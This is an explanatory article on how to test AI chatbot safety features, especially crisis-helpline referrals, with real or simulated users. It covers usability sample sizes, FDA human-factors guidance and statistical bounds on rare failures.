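# Testing AI safety systems with real users: how many participants are needed and when simulated users will do

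## What a test with real users checks

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models (software trained to produce text) that people talk to through a chat window. Companies that offer one to the public usually surround it with a safety system, which includes every part of the product meant to prevent harm to the user, such as crisis detection, warnings, refusals to answer and referrals to a human. Most of these parts depend on the user's cooperation. A warning, for example, protects only someone who notices it, understands it and acts on it.

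Medical device makers have long dealt with this difficulty. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) separates hazards caused by a broken device from hazards that arise in its use. In the second kind, the device may work as designed, but the user fails to perceive, interpret or act on the information it gives.

A component test checks one part alone, for example by running ten thousand labelled messages through a crisis detector and counting the errors. An end-to-end test checks the whole chain, from what a person types to what that person then does. Software engineers use "end-to-end" more narrowly. *The software testing technical terms*, imbus' glossary for professional testers, defines it as running a business process from start to finish under production-like circumstances. A script that types a message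 and confirms that a helpline number appears would satisfy that definition, even though it doesn't test whether a person would call the number.

A component's test scores can be a poor guide to how it performs with users. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b on 396 questions from a standard multiple-choice exam for language models. They then recruited people online to answer the same questions by chatting with one of the two models. When the models were tested alone, GPT-4o led by an average of 25 percentage points. When people used the models, the lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. People worded the questions less completely than the exam did, and they sometimes caught a model's mistakes, which were more frequent with Llama. Both models are long out of date and exam questions are very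 different from a crisis, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The mechanism should still apply, since users of any assistant decide what to type and what to do with the reply.

### An invented crisis referral, step by step

In this invented example, with invented numbers, an assistant refers users to a helpline if they disclose suicidal thoughts, whether openly or by hinting. A classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, detects 95% of these disclosures. The app then shows a message with the helpline's number for 98% of the detected disclosures, and technical faults prevent it from doing so for the rest. Of the users who get the message, 70% read it, and 40% of those who read it contact the helpline.

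| Step | Share who pass, of those who reached it | Share left, of all who disclosed | Final share if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system detects the disclosure | 95% | 95% | 27% |
| The system shows the referral | 98% | 93% | 27% |
| The user reads it | 70% | 65% | 37% |
| The user acts on it | 40% | 26% | 65% |

The product, 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.70 × 0.40, is about 0.26, so roughly 26 of every 100 people who disclose reach the helpline. Tests of the software alone would show only the 95% and 98%. A perfect classifier would raise the number who reach the helpline from 26 to 27, while rewording the message so that 45% of readers act on it, instead of 40%, would raise it to 29.

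Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the overall rate only if each rate describes the people who completed the step before, which separate component tests do not guarantee. Suppose half the users read the referral 90% of the time and the other half 50%, for an average of 70%. Suppose also that one half would act 60% of the time after reading and the other half 20%, for an average of 40%. If the half more likely to read is also more likely to act, 32% of the referrals shown are read and acted on. If that half is less likely to act, the figure is 24%. The component scores are the same in both cases, so only a test that follows the same people from start to finish can tell them apart.

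In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described a classifier that scans conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm risk and triggers a banner pointing to helplines. It reported that Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that carried clear risk and in 86% of longer test conversations. These figures measure the model's replies. Anthropic did not report how many people sought help after seeing the banner. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review from the helpline Crisis Text Line, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) found that many studies count offering a crisis resource as evidence of an appropriate response. They found no research on whether young people use the resources that chatbots recommend. The companies hold the click-through data, and outside researchers cannot access it.

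*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) followed people further along the chain, from detection to use of crisis services. It studied Koko, a peer-support app whose classifier flagged posts that suggested a crisis and whose chatbot then listed crisis services. The classifier caught 64% of the posts that trained human coders had marked as crises. Some hours later, the app asked flagged users whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who had received only the list and who answered, 39.8% said yes. More than half of all flagged users never answered, and counting them all as a "no" lowers the figure to 16.1%. Multiplying these two figures by 64% suggests that roughly 10% to 25% of users in crisis were flagged and then reported trying a service. The estimate is rough because the 64% is a share of posts,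 while the follow-up figures are shares of people. With detection at 64%, making it perfect would raise the final figure by more than half, which qualifies the lesson of the invented example.

A test with real users checks whether people in danger use the helpline number they are shown. If they don't, a classifier could score 100% and they would still be without help. Among the Koko users who said they were unlikely to use the services, 53.1% just wanted to chat and 42.5% did not want the police called. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to an AI system in a mental health crisis. Over half had never tried a helpline, and a third had gone to the chatbot because they feared that a human would judge them. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a user of 988, the US crisis line, felt that its check of their location had invaded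 their privacy, and a mental health professional warned that a bare number can feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them".

### When to test, and who plays the user

A formative test takes place during design and looks for problems that the team can still fix. It can use rough prototypes. The FDA allows even company employees to take part, though their familiarity with the product can make the results misleading. A validation test uses the finished design and is meant to show that intended users can use it safely. For this test, the FDA wants participants who represent the actual users, realistic conditions, and every critical task, meaning one where a mistake could cause serious harm. It also rules out asking participants to think aloud, since people don't do that in ordinary use. If a team skips formative testing and its validation test reveals design flaws, that test has in effect been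 a formative one, and the team still has to run a validation test.

These rules are less strict than they may sound. On 29 May 2026, FDA issued further guidance on which device makers should submit validation data. A maker whose device involves critical tasks may now have grounds to leave the data out, depending on the interface's history of use, its complexity and the risk controls already in place (Lenz, 2026, *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*). General-purpose chatbots face even fewer requirements. Zuromski and colleagues describe a largely self-regulatory environment in which companies build the product and then the measures used to grade it.

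Recruiting real participants is slow and expensive, and a test about suicide can put them at risk. This makes simulated users appealing. A simulated user (also called a synthetic user) is a language model instructed or trained to play a person talking to the system under test. Its instructions usually contain a persona, a written description of whom to play, such as a 19-year-old student who hints at suicidal thoughts and changes the subject when asked. A second language model, called a judge model, then scores the conversation against a written rubric. Anthropic tests this way for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. One Claude model plays out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges, another grades the transcript, and people spot-check the grades. In the invented chain, such a set-up could test detection and display thousands of times overnight,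 but whether it can test reading and acting is disputed.

### Safe for which user

A judge model's safety ratings can depend on what information it has about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro health and finance questions modelled on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A judge model, OpenAI's o3, then scored the answers for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once using a client's profile.

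The answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable profiles, with all three models and in both subjects. For low-vulnerability profiles, they scored the same as for the generic user or slightly higher. In one of the paper's examples, a reply about getting in shape for a big event recommends a moderate calorie deficit and regular cardio. This advice suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but endangers a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

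Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could close the gap by mentioning their circumstances. They added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question, choosing either the facts that regular chatbot users said they would disclose or the ones that professionals thought most relevant. The two rankings largely agreed. Even with five facts, the scores for highly vulnerable profiles rose only from 3 to almost 4, a point below the score that the judge gave without the profile.

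No human expert checked the judge model's scores, a serious weakness that the study acknowledges. A judge model given a list of someone's debts and illnesses may mark an answer down more or less than a clinician would. The study was also a component test, because nobody acted on the advice. The two-point drop is best treated as evidence that scores fall, not of how far they fall, but they fell in every combination of model and subject.

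The choice of participants also seems to matter. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), participants ranked six possible replies to a message disclosing suicidal thoughts. Three replies kept the conversation going, and three offered resources or a handoff to a human. Positive scores indicated a preference for resources or a handoff. People with no suicidal thoughts in the past year scored +1.30, people who had had such thoughts scored +0.54, and people with two or more markers of risk scored +0.07. These are stated preferences, and behaviour may differ. Still, a team that tests its referral on healthy volunteers risks measuring its appeal to people who do not need it.

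### Four claims behind one question

A team has to replace the question "Is it safe?", which can't be answered with any sample size, with a claim that a count of people or conversations could refute. Four such claims cover most of what teams want to know.

The most modest claim is "we found the serious problems", which suits a formative test. The participants should include every group likely to use the feature differently, because a problem that only older users have will not show up in a test with students. The outcome is any observed problem and its cause, such as a user mistaking the crisis banner for an advertisement. The unit is the person, because someone who has misread the banner once will probably misread it again, so ten conversations with that user reveal little more than one. A dozen or two participants can be enough to find these problems, but not to estimate a failure rate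 reliably.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 participants, even if none of them experiences a failure. The participants have to resemble the people who will disclose a crisis, in roughly their real proportions, and the team has to decide beforehand whether a failure means a missed disclosure, an unread referral or a person who never sought help. The team needs to choose just as carefully whether to count people, messages or conversations. Ajmani and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That estimate counts people, about 1.2 million of 800 million weekly users, whereas error rates for software often count messages or conversations. If a system fails in 1% of conversations, independently each time, a user who has ten conversations faces almost a 10% chance of at least one failure. A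 product could therefore meet a 1% limit per conversation but far exceed it per person.

To show that version B works better than version A, a team assigns people at random to one version or the other. The person is again the natural unit, because someone who has seen B can no longer be treated as someone who hasn't. The participants should be the people the change is meant to influence, and the result can depend on which outcome the team measures. In the Koko trial, half the users got an additional exchange that answered common reasons for not calling, for instance by explaining that the police very rarely visit callers. Among users who replied to the follow-up, 48.9% of those who got the addition said they had used a crisis service, against 39.8% of those who did not. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar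 idea on the Dutch helpline's website, with visitors who had severe suicidal thoughts and little inclination to call. The protocol called for 775 people. The main outcome was clicks on a direct link to the helpline, and the tailored text did no better than the plain text, at 33.1% against 35.7%, a difference well within chance. But readers of the tailored text rated themselves more likely to make contact later, so it would have won if the main outcome had been stated intention. An outcome can also be too narrow to capture every benefit. According to Anthropic, Claude's crisis messages may now offer a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through suicidal moments, as well as helplines. A count of calls would miss everyone who completed the plan and felt no need to call.

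Testing the remaining claim, "the feature does no harm", requires people who see the referral by mistake, whom tests of the other three claims can leave out. Koko's classifier wrongly flagged about 2% of the posts that were not crises. If the invented assistant had that error rate and 10,000 members of the public each sent it one message, with 0.15% of them in crisis, the referral would reach about 14 people who need it and 200 who do not. It could distress people in either group or teach them to keep quiet next time. Zuromski and colleagues report that some adults in crisis found a chatbot's referral distressing, and they raise the possibility that a warm, validating chatbot leads young people to put off seeking other help. Effects like these take days or weeks to appear, so the test must follow each person over time and cannot treat a polite end to a conversation as evidence of no harm.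 The team must also state in advance how much worsening it would count as harm, because no sample can show that an effect is exactly zero. The smaller that margin, the more participants the test needs.

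## How many participants find the problems

A short formula gives the number of participants that a team needs to find the serious problems. Suppose that a crisis banner looks so much like an advertisement that some users skip it. The discovery probability, p, is the chance that one participant runs into this problem during the test. The chance that a participant does not run into it is 1 − p. If the participants don't influence one another, the chance that two of them both miss it is (1 − p)², and the chance that n of them all miss it is (1 − p)^n. What remains is the chance that at least one person reveals the problem:

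1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.31 and five participants, the chance that everyone misses the problem is 0.69^5, or about 16%, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 84%. If an interface has many problems with the same p, the formula also gives the average share of them that a test will find. Most of the dispute about sample sizes is about whether all problems have the same p.

A team first chooses C, the probability it wants of finding a given problem. The test then needs ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) participants, rounded up, where p is the probability that a single participant reveals the problem.

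| Share of users who run into the problem (p) | Chance that 5 people reveal it | Chance that 15 people reveal it | People needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 97% | over 99.9% | 4 |
| 0.31 | 84% | 99.6% | 7 |
| 0.20 | 67% | 96% | 11 |
| 0.10 | 41% | 79% | 22 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 54% | 45 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 26% | 114 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 14% | 230 |

For rare problems, the last column is close to 2.3 divided by p, so a problem half as common takes about twice as many people to find. The 90% applies to each problem separately. If a product has ten unrelated problems that each affect 5% of users, a test with 45 people will find nine of them on average, but it will find all ten only 35% of the time.

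### Where the five-user rule came from

Robert Virzi of GTE Laboratories reported in 1992 that four or five participants were enough to find about 80% of a product's usability problems, and that severe problems tended to turn up early. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) fitted the discovery formula to data from 11 studies and got an average p of 0.31, which gives the 84% for five participants. MeasuringU's *Sample Sizes for Usability Studies* describes how findings like these were simplified over time into the "magic number 5".

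The average is a weak basis for a rule about users. Only five of the 11 studies tested users. In the other six, evaluators checked the interface against a list of design principles. The values of p also varied widely. For an office suite tested with users, Nielsen and Landauer estimated p at 0.12, which means that five people would find 47% of the problems. For a telephone banking system, inspected by people who knew both usability and that kind of interface, p was 0.58, and five of them would find 99%. The paper lists several things that p depends on, including the system, the test method, the skill of the person running the test and how finished the design is. Problems may be easier to find in a rough first version than in one the team has already corrected several times. A crisis feature close to release is therefore likely to have a lower p than it had as a sketch.

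The value of p also depends on the experimenter. Nielsen and Landauer point out that the participant has to experience the problem and the experimenter has to realise that they did. In a test of a crisis referral, someone who never noticed the banner can look exactly the same on a recording as someone who read it and decided to ignore it. Unless the team asks participants afterwards, it may miss a problem that half of them had.

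Nielsen and Landauer based their estimates on costs and benefits, not on a claim that five people find everything worth finding. For a medium-large project, they assumed that a test costs $3,000 plus $1,000 per participant and that each problem found is worth $15,000. The return per dollar was highest at about three participants, but each additional participant was worth more than they cost up to the fifteenth. The corresponding limits were seven for a small project, where a problem was worth $1,000, and 20 for a very large one, where it was worth $200,000. The reason to stop earlier was that teams usually fix what the first few participants found and then test again, partly because fixes introduce new problems.

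On this reading, the five-user rule is advice about dividing a budget over several rounds, and it is still good advice for formative tests. It offers little support for using only five users in a final test, because no later round can catch what that test missed. A safety team would also consider an unread crisis referral much more serious than a confusing menu, and in this model more serious problems justify more participants.

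James Lewis of IBM checked Virzi's claims in 1994 with data from a test in which 15 people used an office suite. Nielsen and Landauer's lowest p came from the same test. Lewis confirmed that the formula described the diminishing returns well, and that four or five people find 80% of the problems if p is between 0.32 and 0.42. But p was only 0.16 in the office suite test, meaning that the average participant ran into 16% of the 145 problems it uncovered. At that rate, five people find 58% of the problems, and ten are needed to find 80%.

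Lewis also could not confirm that severe problems show up first. The correlation between how serious a problem was and how many people ran into it was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Virzi had found a correlation of 0.46 in an earlier test, but the people who rated severity in that test had also watched the sessions, and seeing a problem repeatedly may make it seem worse. Later data have mostly been closer to Lewis's figure. This result matters more for a safety test than Lewis's other one, because if severity and frequency are unrelated, a test that finds 85% of the problems should be expected to miss 15% of the dangerous ones too.

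### Rare problems and the average

Using an average p in the formula makes a test look more thorough than it is. Suppose an interface has 20 problems. Half of all users run into each of the ten common ones, and one user in 20 runs into each of the ten rare ones. The average p is 0.275, so the formula predicts that five participants will find 80% of the problems, or 16. They will actually find 97% of the common problems and 23% of the rare ones, which is 12 of the 20, or 60%. Finding 80% takes 18 participants.

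The error always goes in this direction. With five participants, raising p from 0.275 to 0.5 increases the chance of finding a problem by 17 percentage points, while lowering p from 0.275 to 0.05 reduces it by 57. Common problems cannot make up for rare ones, because finding the same problem again does not increase the number of problems found.

The error gets worse when the team must estimate p from its own test, as it nearly always must, because the data leave out problems that nobody ran into. Nielsen and Landauer estimate both p and the total number of problems from two averages, which are how many problems one participant finds and how many different problems two participants find between them. In the invented interface, these averages are 5.5 and 8.48. The method estimates p as 2 − 8.48/5.5, or 0.46, and the total as 5.5/0.46, or 12. After five sessions the team will have found about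 12 problems, so it will conclude that it is finished when eight problems remain, nearly all of them rare.

A better warning sign is the number of problems that only one participant ran into. The office suite had 76 of these, more than half of the 145. That is an average of about five for each of the 15 participants, so a sixteenth would probably have revealed nearly five new problems. The fitted formula predicts only about three. Nielsen and Landauer took the 76 as a sign that more problems remained. Any team can do this division after each round of testing without guessing p.

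Faulkner's *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), the best-known test of the five-user rule, also shows this unevenness. Faulkner tested one piece of software with 60 people with varying experience of computers and of the software. The study then drew 100 random sets of five people from the 60, 100 sets of ten, and so on, and calculated the share of all known problems each set had found. The table's last column gives the formula's results with p = 0.32, the value that matches Faulkner's average for five people.

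| People in the set | Worst of 100 sets | Average set | Formula with p = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% | 85% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% | 98% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% | 99.96% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% | over 99.99% |

(The paper's abstract gives 80% for the worst set of ten. The 82% comes from the full table, which FDA reprinted.)

So the five-user rule was right about the average. But a team runs only one test, and while some of Faulkner's sets of five found 99% of the problems, another found barely more than half. A team couldn't tell from the results of a single five-person test which kind of set it had recruited. Going from five people to ten raised the worst result more than the average, which is the better argument for a larger sample.

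The averages also rise more slowly than the formula predicts. By the formula, 20 people should miss 0.04% of the problems, but Faulkner's sets of 20 missed 1.6% on average. This is expected when some problems are much rarer than others. If anything, Faulkner's figures overstate the share of problems that small sets find, because they leave out problems that none of the 60 participants ran into.

### FDA's minimum of 15

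FDA recommends at least 15 participants for the validation test of a medical device, and at least 15 from each group if the device has several distinct groups of users. FDA explains why it did not calculate this number in an appendix to its 2016 guidance. The discovery formula assumes that p is fixed and known, that every participant is equally likely to run into a given problem, and that problems don't affect one another. FDA considers all three assumptions unrealistic. People differ in ability and experience, and nobody knows before a test how visible the problems will be. A formula for the "correct" sample size would be extremely difficult to develop, so the agency used Faulkner's data instead. In that data, groups of 15 found at least 90% of the problems and 97% on average, and doubling the group size to 30 raised the average by less than two points. FDA calls 15 a practical minimum and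 warns that some types of device may need more.

This is weak evidence for such an influential number. It comes from Faulkner's test of one piece of software, whose problems were mostly easy to run into. "At least 90%" refers to the lowest result in 100 random draws, not a guarantee. In any software, a problem that affects one user in 20 has a 54% chance of appearing in a test with 15 people.

The number is easier to defend because FDA describes validation testing as primarily qualitative. The team records every use error and asks which part of the interface caused it and whether a design change could prevent it. The team doesn't estimate how often each error happens or compare the count with a pass mark.

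Two of FDA's examples show how this works. In the first, a hypothetical one, three participants start to flush an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. In interviews, they say the options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no mistake mention the same confusion. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests again. In the second, several people using a blood-testing meter skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger. They have read the warning and understand the risk, but say "that's just not how I do it". FDA would accept the remaining risk, because further changes to the interface would be unlikely to help and the meter's benefits outweigh the danger of infection.

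By this standard, a single error can be enough to require a redesign, while in other cases several errors may not be. A participant who mistakes the crisis banner for an advertisement is like the people with the infusion line. One who reads it, understands it and would still rather not call is closer to the people who skipped the wipe, but the team should be slow to conclude that no design change would help, since a message can address some of the reasons people give for not calling. The team can't report "15 out of 15 succeeded" as a success rate, because that result is still compatible with a failure rate of 18%.

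FDA revised the guidance on 3 August 2026, for the first time since 2016, but the sample size appears unchanged. Research Collective, a human factors firm, lists the three changes in FDA's revision history: new definitions, a rewritten section on documentation, and the removal of an appendix containing a model report. None concerns the number of participants. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) also describes the core expectations as unchanged, including validation with representative users from each distinct group.

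### Fifteen people from which groups?

Users differ in many ways, and each additional group requires another 15 participants. FDA treats two groups as distinct if they would perform different tasks with the device, or if their characteristics would probably change how they interact with it. It always separates children from adults, and professionals from lay people. It also tells manufacturers to consider other differences that could particularly affect use, such as age, literacy, impairments or occupation, and to decide on the groups using earlier analysis and formative tests. Within each group, the participants should cover the range of people who will use the product.

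The reasoning behind FDA's rule fits the crisis feature from the invented example, although the rule does not bind the maker of a general-purpose assistant. At least three groups of users seem distinct. The first is adults who have recently had suicidal thoughts. The second is teenagers with such thoughts, who may worry about what their parents will find out or may never have phoned a stranger. The third is people who write about a friend or relative. They need to learn what to say to that person and whom to call on that person's behalf, and a banner that reads "You are not alone" may look to them like a mistake. Owners of different phone brands count as distinct groups only if the banner looks different on their screens. People who read poorly or are using a second language could be a fourth group. If the team can't add a fourth group, it should at least recruit some of these people into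 each of the other three.

That makes 45 participants. The team has a 90% chance of seeing a problem that affects 5% of users in all three groups, but only a 54% chance of seeing one that affects 5% of teenagers and nobody else. If each group has its own problem that affects 10% of its members, the team has about a 50% chance of finding all three.

Recruiting by group still does much better than recruiting 45 users at random. Suppose that one user in ten is a teenager and that 20% of teenagers misread the banner. Those teenagers make up 2% of all users, so 45 random participants have a 60% chance of revealing the problem, while 15 teenagers have a 96% chance. However, the sample no longer resembles the population, so the team can't add up the results from the three groups and report the total as an overall failure rate.

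Before this final test, the team can follow the logic behind the five-user rule and run three formative rounds with five new people from each group, making repairs after each round. Nielsen and Landauer expect a problem that survives one round to be as easy to find in the next, so 15 people in each group have a chance to find a flaw that was present from the start. Only five have a chance to find a flaw introduced by the second repair, and nobody can find one introduced by the last repair until the validation test. That test brings the total to 90 people, half of whom take part while the design is still easy to change.

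The groups need members who have had such thoughts, or people who can credibly stand in for them, and finding them will usually be harder than recruiting enough participants.

### When the assistant's answers vary

All of these figures come from fixed interfaces, where every participant could see the same screen. FDA's reasoning also applies fairly well to a crisis banner with fixed wording. But the assistant's reply above the banner can vary between participants. In practice they will type different messages, and most assistants choose their words partly at random, so even the same message can get different answers.

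This variation lowers p. Suppose that in one conversation out of ten the assistant puts the referral after six paragraphs of advice, and that half of the users who get such a reply never reach the referral. The discovery probability p is then 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.05, and a test needs 45 participants to have a 90% chance of seeing the problem. If the assistant did this in every conversation, p would be 0.50 and four participants would be enough.

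Open-ended tasks have a similar effect even when the software stays the same. *How To Specify the Participant Group Size for Usability Studies*, a guide for practitioners, cites work by Spool and Schroeder in which five people given very open tasks would probably have found only 35% of the problems. That implies a p of about 0.08, so a 90% chance of finding a given problem would require 27 people. Few tasks are more open than talking to a chatbot about one's life. The guide considers five to ten participants a sensible starting point for ordinary studies and recommends more when the tasks are complex or safety is at stake.

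Researchers still use the old sample sizes to test chatbots. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026) tested a conversational adviser for laptop buyers with seven participants, the number Nielsen and Landauer calculated in 1993 for small projects. The participants rated the adviser favourably, but their comments while using it revealed seven problems, the worst being how it explained its rankings. Seven participants was a reasonable number for a shopping tool. But if each had one conversation, there was only a 52% chance that a fault affecting one conversation in ten would appear.

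A team can partly restore p by splitting the work. It can have software generate thousands of replies to crisis messages, pick out the faulty kinds, and show each kind to real people as a fixed transcript. In the example, p goes back up to 0.50, and four people are enough to show that readers miss a buried referral. But these participants are reading an answer to somebody else's message. Chang and colleagues found that people's questions are less complete than exam questions, and a test with prepared transcripts would miss any fault that depends on how real users write. Such transcripts can therefore reduce the number of live conversations a team needs, but can't replace them all.

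Another option is to let each participant have several conversations. If half of all people would overlook a buried referral every time, and each participant has five conversations, p rises to about 0.20 and the team needs 11 people instead of 45. The team recruits fewer people but has to run 55 conversations. Repeated conversations also suit a crisis feature badly, because a participant who has seen the referral once will look for it the next time. FDA faced the same difficulty with defibrillators in public buildings, and wants only one session per participant because nobody gets a second attempt in real use. The first encounter is probably what matters for a crisis referral too. Repeated conversations make more sense for problems that persist as users become familiar with the system, such as an assistant losing track of what the user disclosed earlier.

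Variable answers also make it unclear what "90% of the problems" would mean. A fixed interface has a finite list of problems, so Faulkner could treat the problems found by 60 people as a roughly complete list. An assistant can go wrong in new ways for as long as people find new things to tell it. The formula still works, because it applies to one problem at a time and p can include the assistant's randomness. A team with 45 participants can still claim a 90% chance of having seen any particular problem that affects at least 5% of people like them in a test like this one, but it can't claim to have found 90% of all the problems.

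FDA has no separate number of participants for such products. At a town hall in July 2026, published as FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), Anthony Maiorana of the agency's human factors team said that one reason FDA has not defined "complex interface" is that artificial intelligence and adaptive algorithms keep changing what counts as one. But FDA already requires a validation test to use the final design, so a team testing an assistant has to freeze the model, its instructions and its settings until the last session is over. If the provider replaces the model after the eighth of 15 participants, the team has tested one product with eight people and another with seven.

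## How many participants bound a rare failure

The 18% failure rate that 15 successes out of 15 still allow comes from running the discovery formula backwards. Let q be the true failure rate, meaning the share of intended users for whom the feature fails. The chance that n independent participants all have no failure is then (1 − q)^n. The upper confidence bound is the value of q at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

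(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test with 15 participants shows no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would show at least one failure.

For larger samples, q is roughly 3/n, a shortcut known as the "rule of three". It follows from taking logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − q) = −2.996, because ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no blood vessel injury had led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the true rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

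If one failure occurs, the team adds the chance of exactly one failure, n × q × (1 − q)^(n−1), to the chance of none, and finds the n at which the sum falls to 5%. The table gives the number of participants for each case.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
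| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

The same arithmetic applies to tests without people. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers from a model. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, a set of 520 prompts will almost certainly produce at least one. If the rate is 0.1%, the same set will produce none 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that a test with no harmful answers is good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones.

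A feature is likely to pass a test only if its failure rate is considerably lower than the bound. With 299 participants and no failures allowed, a feature that fails 0.5% of users passes only 22% of the time, and one that fails 0.1% passes 74% of the time. If the team recruits 473 people and allows one failure, the feature that fails 0.1% of users passes 92% of the time.

### A bound is not an estimate

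The bound is the highest failure rate consistent with the data. A feature tested on 15 people has a bound of 18% and one tested on 299 has a bound of 1%, but this doesn't mean the first is 18 times as dangerous.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding the bounds for separate steps gives a combined bound that is too pessimistic. Suppose 299 people all notice a referral, and another 299 people who have noticed it all understand it. Each step has a bound of 1%, so adding them gives 2%. If the two steps together failed 2% of users, both tests would show no failures only about 0.2% of the time. The correct bound for the two steps together is 1%.

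*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* goes further and argues that cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. It proposes a Bayesian alternative, in which the team states what it already knows as a probability distribution and updates that with the test results. If the earlier evidence is worth as much as 100 participants without a failure, 199 more without a failure are enough for a bound of 1%. It is hard to decide how much the earlier evidence is worth. A company that trusts its product will tend to value that evidence highly, so an outside judge has good reason to ask for the bound calculated without it as well.

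### Why more conversations don't replace people

Extra conversations cost less than extra participants, so a team might try to reach 299 observations by asking 60 people to have five conversations each. But the formula assumes that observations are independent, and conversations with the same person may not be, because someone who hints at suicidal thoughts in a way that the classifier misses will probably do so again.

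The design effect measures how much information a study loses by collecting several conversations from each person. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per person and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations with the same person. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is how many people with one conversation each would give an equally precise estimate. With five conversations per person and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 300 conversations have an effective sample size of about 136.

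*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes this kind of correction as a sliding scale. The 300 conversations would count as 300 if ρ were 0 and as 60 if ρ were 1. Each extra conversation per person also adds less than the one before, and with ρ at 0.3, the effective sample size for 60 people can never exceed 60/0.3, or 200, however many conversations they have. At five conversations each, the team would need 132 people to reach an effective sample size of 299.

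The better way to bound the failure rate is a beta-binomial model, which lets the rate differ from person to person. For 60 people without a failure and a ρ of 0.3, it gives a bound of about 1.6%, compared with 1.0% if the conversations are treated as independent. Putting the effective sample size of 136 into the rule of three gives 2.2%, but Kaur advises against this because the design effect corrects the variance of an estimate, while the exact formula needs a whole number of independent trials.

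Effective sample sizes work in some approximate formulas. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated a classifier that was right about 90% of the time on several texts from each person. Two standard types of confidence interval were accurate once they used the effective sample size and also allowed for the small number of people. But ρ could be estimated in those simulations because the classifier made errors. When a test has no failures, the team has to take ρ from an earlier round or assume a high value. The only bound that doesn't need ρ is on the share of people who would have a failure. If 60 people each have five conversations without a failure, at most 4.9% of people like them would have a failure in five conversations.

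### When one user in 667 is at risk

For a crisis feature, the 299 participants have to be people who disclose a crisis, since only their conversations test the referral. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week show explicit signs of one. A team that recruited users at random would therefore need about 200,000 people to include 299 at risk, and would have to follow them all for a week because far fewer would show these signs in a single session.

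Testing the classifier alone runs into the same problem. Recall is the share of real cases that a classifier catches, so, as Anglin explains, only real cases count towards the sample for measuring it. Measuring a recall of 95% to within 2.5 percentage points takes about 300 crisis messages. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages. At that rate, finding 300 would mean labeling about 600,000 random messages.

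The prevalence figures are uncertain. OpenAI cautions that when events are this rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the reported numbers a lot. If the true share of users were half as large, the random sample would need 400,000 people.

### Recruiting people at risk

The most direct solution is to recruit only people who have recently had suicidal thoughts, which reduces the number of participants needed from 200,000 to 299. Such a study needs its own safeguards, and its bound on the failure rate applies only to people like those who took part. Recruiters find participants through clinics, support groups and questionnaires, so they mostly reach people who have already told someone about their suicidal thoughts.

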